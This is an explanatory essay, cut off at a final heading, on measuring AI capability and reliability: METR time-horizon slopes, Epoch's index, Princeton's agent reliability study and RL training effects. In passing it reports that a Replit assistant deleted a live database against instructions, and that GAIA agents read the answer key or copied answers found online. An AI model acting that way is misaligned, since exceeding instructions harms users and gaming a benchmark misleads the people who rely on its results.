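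One of METR's checks shows how much a few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The drop came mainly from removing RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning engineering tasks that involve optimising something. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed one of these tasks on every run, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation work in general. The improvement on the first task looks like a new ability and the improvement on the other three looks like greater reliability,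 but all four lengthen the same 50% horizon in METR's fit.

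## The view that one ability explains both

Opus 4.6's gains on RE-Bench could have had a single cause. If one underlying ability determines how well a system does on every task, an increase in that ability shifts the whole success curve towards harder tasks, which raises both reliability and the ceiling. Both would then measure the same ability, so dividing a gain between them would not identify two separate causes.

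In METR's formula, this means every system has the same slope b and only the 50% horizon h differs. Each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^b. A METR fit of this kind, described below, implies a common slope of about 0.84, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

Consider a task that a system completes 10% of the time. The horizon has to double 3.8 times before a successor completes it half the time, another 2.4 times to reach 80%, and another 5.5 times to reach 99%. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months for recent systems. At that pace the three stages last 16 months, 10 months and two years. Someone who followed this one task would see a new ability appear and then wait years for it to become dependable, although the underlying ability had grown steadily throughout. That is the best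 argument for the view: it predicts that reliability will seem to lag, without needing a separate cause for the lag. (The last stage assumes that success can approach 100%, as METR's formula does.)

A constant failure rate would produce something similar. If a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, lowering that chance improves its success on both short and long tasks. METR also leans towards a common trend. The 50% and 80% horizons it measures have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

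### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that gives each AI system one score across benchmarks of many kinds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict a system's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response model again, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. A benchmark has a shallow slope if its tasks vary widely in difficulty, because scores then climb slowly as capability rises. Systems have no slopes of their own, so the formula has no way to describe one that is unusually dependable for its level of capability.

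Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 fails 17% of WinoGrande questions and GPT-5 fails 7%, which looks like a reliability gain. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, the same rise in capability would raise the score from 6% to 33%, which looks like a ceiling gain.

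This single score predicts much of the variation in METR's 50% horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the score to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the systems with both measurements and checked it on the rest. The R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Both measures also sped up when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). But an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a change easily.

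However, placing systems on one scale does not show that their success curves have the same shape. The index could give the same score to a dependable system with limited ability and an erratic one that can solve harder problems. The prediction errors would then reveal the difference, because the dependable system would score higher than predicted on easy benchmarks and lower on hard ones. Ho and colleagues examined their errors and found differences by subject instead. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which the second most important difference between systems, after general capability, was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

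This mildly supports the one-ability view, because the most visible departure from a single score had no obvious connection to reliability. But average benchmark scores are poorly suited to detecting differences in reliability. Ho and colleagues point out that many benchmarks contain errors, which cap the score even a perfect system could get. Near that cap, a system's occasional mistakes are hard to distinguish from faulty questions. A single score also hides specialisation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes Epoch AI's own warning that a narrow system may be excellent in its field and still score low.

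The index fits least well when used to predict dependable performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons inferred from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would be consistent with the one-ability view, because messy work can be harder than benchmark tasks of the same length. METR has found gaps of that size between subjects, with horizons on visual computer-use tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. A growing gap is harder to reconcile with that view, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But that record covers only four months at one company, and the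 internal horizons are not measured on METR's tasks.

### Testing a shared slope

METR's data allow a more direct test, because analysts can fit them with one slope for all systems or a separate slope for each. METR compared these options while correcting a mistake in its fitting code, which until March 2026 included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR removed the penalty, it also tried pulling the slopes towards their average. The curves predicted new results better as this pull got stronger, so METR gave all systems the same slope.

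METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. To test prediction, METR took each system and each family in turn, refitted the curves without that system's runs on that family, and then predicted the missing results. Holding out whole families makes the test fairer, since a system's result on one task is a strong hint about its results on near-copies. METR scored the predictions by squared error and by likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The shared slope predicted best on both measures, beating the separate slopes, several curves with different formulas, and flexible curves with no fixed formula.

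This test gave the shared slope a small advantage, because when METR held out one system's runs on a family, other systems' runs on that family still helped to determine the common slope. Nguyen and Fithian removed this advantage by dividing 79 families into five groups and predicting the results in each group, for all 26 systems, from curves fitted only to the other four groups. They combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks to get 12 measures, and the shared slope did better on 11. The exception was a score that counts failures on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and successes on longer ones, with equal weight for every task.

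Nguyen and Fithian then improved on the shared-slope model with two models that also give all systems one slope but let difficulty rise unevenly with human time. This unevenness suggests one reason separately fitted slopes might differ even if one ability explains everything. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a system whose horizon lies in that range succeeds at nearly the same rate across it. METR's formula can only represent this as a shallower curve. But of the four models they compare, only METR's original has separate slopes, so they did not test whether slopes still differ once the time scale is corrected.

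They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR calculated those horizons with separate slopes, so the choice of slopes makes little difference to where most systems rank. The match provides almost no evidence about whether the curves are equally steep, because the 50% horizon measures a curve's position.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

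METR's separate fits suggest a rival story, in which the ceiling has risen faster than reliability. The slope follows from any two horizons:

b = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

In METR's original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which gives a slope of 1.0. Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which gives a slope of 0.6. The 80% horizon grew about fivefold and the 50% horizon twelvefold. The implied 10% horizon grew more than fiftyfold, from under 9 hours to nearly 500. Taken literally, these figures mean that the length of task the systems could do occasionally grew much more than the length they could do reliably.

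But METR changed its task suite in January 2026, between those two measurements, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has horizons of 60 minutes and 10 minutes and a slope of about 0.8, so about half of the apparent decline disappears. The table uses only METR's figures for the new suite, with ratios and slopes calculated from them.

| System | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope |
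|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 | 0.7 |
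| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 | 0.8 |

The ratio did widen from o3 to Opus 4.6. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, one reader said that growth in the 80% horizon had slowed after o3, and another replied that the two horizons had previously moved in lockstep. Others suspected measurement noise and pointed to a METR researcher who thought the same. The last two systems in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are consistent with noise because their ratios are back within or below the range of the systems before Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 50% horizon of probably at least 16 hours, so its ratio is probably at least 5. That is compatible with a shared slope but also with a much shallower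 one.

Opus 4.6's slope is uncertain in any case. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is held at 70 minutes, the slope is 0.9 at the low end of that interval and 0.3 at the high end. These slopes are only rough estimates because the 80% horizon is also uncertain.

Opus 4.6's curve is also too shallow for two known reasons. Occasional failures on very short tasks flatten it, and so do errors in the human times, which tend to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and shorten 80% horizons in general. METR estimated the effect of the errors in human times by adding artificial noise to those times and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which imply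 a slope of about 0.8, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uncorrected slope. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and that the 50% horizon might need no reduction or a reduction of 60%.

Judging by METR's published adjustments, the shared-slope fit gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes before any correction for noise. The slope of 0.84 used above comes from these figures. They put the 10% horizon at about 115 hours, compared with nearly 500 hours under the separate fit. The system's estimated ceiling is therefore about four times as high with separate slopes as with a shared one.

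### Comparing AI systems with people

The forum analysis *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also relies on separate slopes but treats shallower curves as a sign of progress. It starts from the curve that METR fitted to the people who attempted its tasks. On METR's original suite, that curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.55. The analysis defines a human-relative horizon as the task length at which an AI system's curve crosses the human one. With a subscript H for the human curve, setting the two success rates equal gives

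ln t = (b ln h − b_H ln h_H) / (b − b_H)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes on that suite. It succeeds more often than METR's human participants on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less often on longer ones, because the human success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The task length at which model and human success rates are equal had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

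The crossing point moves towards infinity as an AI system's slope approaches the human one, because the denominator approaches zero. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of about 0.84 and crossed at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month, had a slope of about 0.58 and crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the analysis, that number should not be taken at face value, but Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's human participants at every task length that matters in practice.

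"Catching up" here means that the slope becomes shallower, the same change that looked like the ceiling rising faster than reliability. Someone who needs 80% success on long tasks gains little from this if the 80% horizon hardly moves. Someone asking whether AI can replace a particular group of people may reasonably care more about how often those people succeed. But both interpretations require that slopes really differ between models and follow a trend over time, and the evidence for a trend is thin. Even among OpenAI's models alone, excluding GPT-2 and GPT-3, release dates accounted for only about 30% of the variation in slope. Across companies, the trend was statistically significant only with Opus 4.5 included. A commenter found little pattern in the ratios of 50% to 80% horizons for OpenAI's models, with 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

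The human curve is not a firm standard either. METR has said that its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve gives them only a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If well-motivated people would succeed at such a task half the time, Opus 4.5's crossing point in the analysis drops from 444 billion minutes to 36. The human curve also pools people of different skill. Even if each person's success fell steeply at some length, averaging people whose drops come at different lengths would produce a shallow curve. So matching the human slope does not necessarily mean matching any one person's consistency.

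### Why better prediction does not prove equal slopes

A shared slope predicts better in cross-validation, but this does not show that systems really share a slope, because a wrong assumption can predict better than a correct one when data are scarce. METR explains its own finding this way, saying that estimating a slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

Suppose that true slopes average 0.84 and typically differ from that by 0.1, while a slope estimated from one system's runs is typically off by 0.2. Using 0.84 for every system then gives a typical error of 0.1, half the error from using each system's own estimate. But the differences that a shared slope ignores are large enough to matter. Two systems could both have 50% horizons of 10 hours but have slopes of 0.74 and 0.94. The first would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half and a 10% horizon of 195 hours.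 The second would have an 80% horizon of well over two hours and a 10% horizon of 104 hours. Users would notice that the second is more dependable and the first has the higher ceiling, but a shared slope would give both the same curve.

Errors of that size are plausible because METR's suite contains fewer independent tests than its thousands of runs suggest. Eight runs on the same task mostly repeat the same information, and so do tasks from the same family. Long tasks are especially scarce: *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks in the older suite in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best systems of the time. Even Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of uneven and straight difficulty scales was inconclusive for most individual systems, and the uneven scale's advantage became clear only when they pooled all 26.

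METR's experiment with pulling the slopes towards their average is somewhat stronger evidence for equal slopes than a simple comparison of a one-slope model with a many-slope model. If slopes really differ, the best estimate for a system should lie between its own fitted slope and the average, so pulling part of the way should beat pulling all the way. METR didn't find that it did. In the example above, though, the best compromise would cut the typical error only from 0.10 to 0.09, and a test on 80 families could easily miss an improvement that small. METR's result is therefore stronger evidence against large differences in slope between systems, such as a real fall from 1.0 to 0.6, than against small ones.

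## The view that reliability is separate and lags behind

METR's curves show how success falls as tasks get longer, but not how often a system gets different results on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured that directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They argue that reliability is separate from average performance, and that two years of rapid gains in success rates have brought only small gains in reliability.

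### The idea from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars judge a system by more than its average performance. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed the standards in these industries and found four recurring concerns. The first is consistency, and American aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time. The second is robustness. Performance should degrade gradually when conditions get worse, so manufacturers test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The third is that failures should be predictable, and American nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. The fourth is limiting how severe failures are, and aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

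The argument for applying this to AI agents is that a success rate doesn't show differences that matter to users. Users can learn which tasks to give an agent that always solves the same 60% of them, but not one that has a 60% chance of solving any given task. A success rate also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. In 2025 an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told not to.

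Reliability engineers define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can apply this definition to AI agents yet, because people don't agree on what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will meet or under what conditions they will work. They offer their measures as a "working operationalization" until there is agreement. Their use of the word covers much more than dependable success on tasks within reach, including whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether it detects when it is wrong. An agent can do well on some of these measures without completing any tasks.

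### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works at an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

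Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated people's typing, including abbreviations and typos. In some other runs, each call to an outside tool had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. In others, the tools returned the same data in a different format. After finishing a task, the model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent.

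From these runs the team calculated twelve measures, all between 0 and 1. The most important ones work as follows:

- Outcome consistency is high if repeated runs on the same task end the same way.
- Prompt robustness is the success rate on rewritten tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1.
- Calibration is 1 minus the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success. Tasks on which the agent is 80% confident should succeed 80% of the time.
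- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rules.

An overall index averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. It measures predictability with a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

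### Results by dimension

The team publishes its results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. From the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, to the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average success rate rose from 17% to 80% and the reliability index from 0.69 to 0.85. The next table compares an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI and Google. Its figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the *Provider* page for Google, and the pages for *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* on τ-bench.

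| Measure | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% → 63% | 60% → 80% | 53% → 76% | 72% → 82% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.79 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
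| Discrimination | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Compliance | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

Outcome consistency barely changed between the two OpenAI models, even though the success rate on GAIA nearly doubled. It improved between Google's models. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that new models do not reliably become more consistent on both benchmarks. They also found that agents vary more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they take. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using similar kinds of action from run to run and 0.53 for using them in a similar order.

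Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than 2.5 Pro, matched it on GAIA (0.73) and beat it on τ-bench (0.73 against 0.66). The paper attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs diverge more. But the comparison may have been uneven. The team turned off random sampling where it could, leaving only small variations from rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their normal randomness. The paper classes most of its larger recent models as reasoning models and none of its small ones.

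Calibration improved in all four comparisons, but discrimination fell in three of them. The newer models' confidence is closer to their average success rate, but it is often no better as a predictor of which tasks they will fail. Most models handled faults and changed data formats well, scoring near 1, but rewritten instructions still caused failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 14% of its successes on GAIA when the wording changed.

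The largest improvement was in following rules. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.36 for compliance on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, which means the model broke at least one rule on nearly two thirds of the tasks. The newest models break at least one on roughly 3% to 6% of tasks. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

### What outcome consistency measures

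If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, a model scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

This formula treats failure and success symmetrically, so a model that fails every task on every run counts as perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, both score 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, with success rates of 13% and 79%. Those averages imply that Haiku failed all five runs on at least 66% of the tasks, and that Flash succeeded on all five runs on at least 58%. Anyone choosing an assistant would call Flash far more dependable, despite the equal scores.

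As a model steadily improves, its consistency should therefore follow a U-shaped curve. It starts near 1, when every task is too hard, falls as the model begins to solve more tasks some of the time, and rises back towards 1 as it learns to solve them reliably. Rabanser and colleagues noticed part of this pattern in their own data, where some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. They attributed this to models failing those questions every time.

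Using only five runs also makes models look more consistent than they are. A model with a 50% chance of success on a task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its average score is 0.2. In general, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8(2p − 1)², where p is now the true success rate. This formula applies to every model, so the bias does not change their expected ranking, but it shrinks the expected differences between them by a fifth.

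### Corrections and newer models

The preprint used a different formula, which divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at the task's success rate. The numerator was too large by a factor of 5/4 because of an estimation error. Whenever the runs disagreed, the result was below zero and the code set it to 0, so a task with four successes in five scored the same as one with three. In effect, the early figures were the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench showed scores between 0.31 and 0.77 under the old formula, which are not comparable with current ones. Four readers independently alerted the team to the error.

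The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with even odds, for every task. This puts all tasks on the same scale. The measure still depends on a model's success rate, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of accuracy.

The final version also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. The answer key was in a directory that agents could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. Princeton reports that many agents had gone straight to the online copies. The team also added four models released since January 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The general finding held. Improvements on τ-bench were small, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, so its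 evidence stops at May 2026.

### Holding accuracy fixed

Because consistency depends on the success rate, a fair comparison has to remove that dependence. One way is to compare the run-to-run variation with the most that a model could show at its overall success rate P:

adjusted consistency = 1 − (average of p(1 − p) over tasks) / (P(1 − P))

This is 0 if the model has the same chance of success on every task and 1 if its result on each task never varies. The next table shows it for the published scores, after removing the five-run bias.

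| Model | Released | GAIA, published | GAIA, adjusted | τ-bench, published | τ-bench, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
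| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The adjustment separates Haiku from Flash, and it shrinks the improvement in Google's models on GAIA from about 0.1 to about 0.05. Neither adjusted column has a strong upward trend. The τ-bench figures are especially rough, since with only 26 tasks they could easily be off by 0.1. So reliability still lags in the sense that success rates rose much faster than adjusted consistency.

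But the one-ability view also predicts that adjusted consistency will hardly change. If a model's ability rises and its success curve keeps its shape, the model becomes dependable on some tasks and begins to succeed occasionally on others that were impossible before. If the difficulties of GAIA's tasks follow a bell curve and only ability differs between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then 2.5 Pro's results imply a published consistency of about 0.81 at Flash's success rate. Flash scored 0.84. The same calculation from GPT-5.2's results gives 0.56 for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.60. Chance alone could explain gaps of that size. Flat consistency is therefore weak evidence that reliability has fallen behind ability.

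The overall index has a related problem. Predictability accounts for about four fifths of its rise from Haiku to Flash, and the Brier score rises automatically with accuracy if a model is always confident. If the model reports 100% confidence on every task, the score equals its success rate. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 59% and a Brier score of 0.60, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 82% and 0.83, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 81% and 0.82. These models probably reported near-certainty on every task, and their calibration improved because their success rates rose closer to their stated confidence. GPT-5.5's gain is more genuine, because its calibration of 0.89 is well above its success rate of 80% and its confidence helps separate successes from failures.

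It is also unclear what "lagging" means when the two scales differ. Haiku already scored 0.92 for robustness, so a third of the index had little room to rise. From Haiku to Flash, the success rate rose by 76% of its remaining distance to a perfect score, and the index by 52%. The index still lags, but by less than the raw gains of 63 percentage points and 0.16 suggest.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

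A more basic objection is that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A model that gets everything right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but call it "practically vacuous" for real ones. Present models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models can have the same success rate and fail in different ways.

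Their data support that last point. Four of the models had success rates between 31% and 34% on GAIA, but their outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 is also much less consistent on GAIA than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after the adjustment for accuracy. A single ability score would miss these differences. But they may not be stable traits of the models, because GPT-5.5 was the more consistent of the two on τ-bench. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and acknowledges that another could give different results.

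The argument from harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company that wants an agent for one fixed job, such as processing refunds, because the agent doesn't need to keep up with new benchmarks. If ability keeps rising, the agent may become dependable at that job without any work aimed at reliability, unless some slips on easy tasks persist however able the model becomes. So the evidence that reliability is a separate property is better than the evidence that it lags. How long the company would have to wait also depends on how it uses the agent. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but Rabanser and colleagues would not let it run unattended.

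## The view that training mainly makes existing abilities dependable

Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates had risen much faster than reliability. Some researchers think nearly the opposite happens during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the main method behind reasoning models. In their view, this training makes models far more dependable on problems they could already solve occasionally, but hardly adds to the problems they can solve at all. If they are right, nearly all of the rise in average score from this training is a reliability gain, and the ceiling depends on the base model, meaning the model before this training.

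### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common algorithm called GRPO then scores each solution relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

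The algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Over many rounds, the model's occasional correct solutions become its usual ones.

If all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model would have to learn from exactly these problems to expand the range of problems it can solve. A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but the chance is under 1% if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time.

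The ceiling could still rise indirectly, because practice on easier problems may carry over to harder ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model that becomes more dependable at single steps can solve long problems it could not solve before.

### Yue and colleagues' comparison

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. If training teaches new abilities, the trained model should keep a higher pass@k even when k is large, whereas the base model should catch up if training only makes existing solutions more likely.

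The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME problems. Other experiments tested two coding models and one that reasons about images.

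The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models generally overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the starting model could solve 23. After training, it could solve one new problem but could no longer solve four of the original 23.

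The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model over the course of training. Omni-MATH is a set of competition problems, and the model trained on a part of it separate from the problems used for testing.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
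| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained about three points at pass@1 on Omni-MATH and lost more than four at pass@256. On MATH500, however, all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried produced models that slightly beat the base model at pass@256.

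They also tried distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long solutions written by a stronger one. This raised the whole pass@k curve, even at large k. So the small models could still learn to solve new problems, but reinforcement learning on its own did not teach them to.

### Lucky guesses

When k is large, guessing can raise pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of picking the right answer at least once. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, which inflates their pass@k. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct.

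They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model could not have memorised those problems, which came out after its training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, the difference was small because the base model soon found sound solutions itself. On Minerva, training brought no improvement.

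Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions themselves, focusing on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after problems that were easy to guess were removed, the base model had sound solutions to five of six and the trained model to four of six. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the coding results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

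The stricter measure can also count an unsolved problem as solved, because a judge that occasionally approves bad reasoning may do so at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a majority or all of the judgements to agree. Guessing probably explains part of the base model's recovery on AIME, but not the pattern across mathematics, coding and images.

### Longer training

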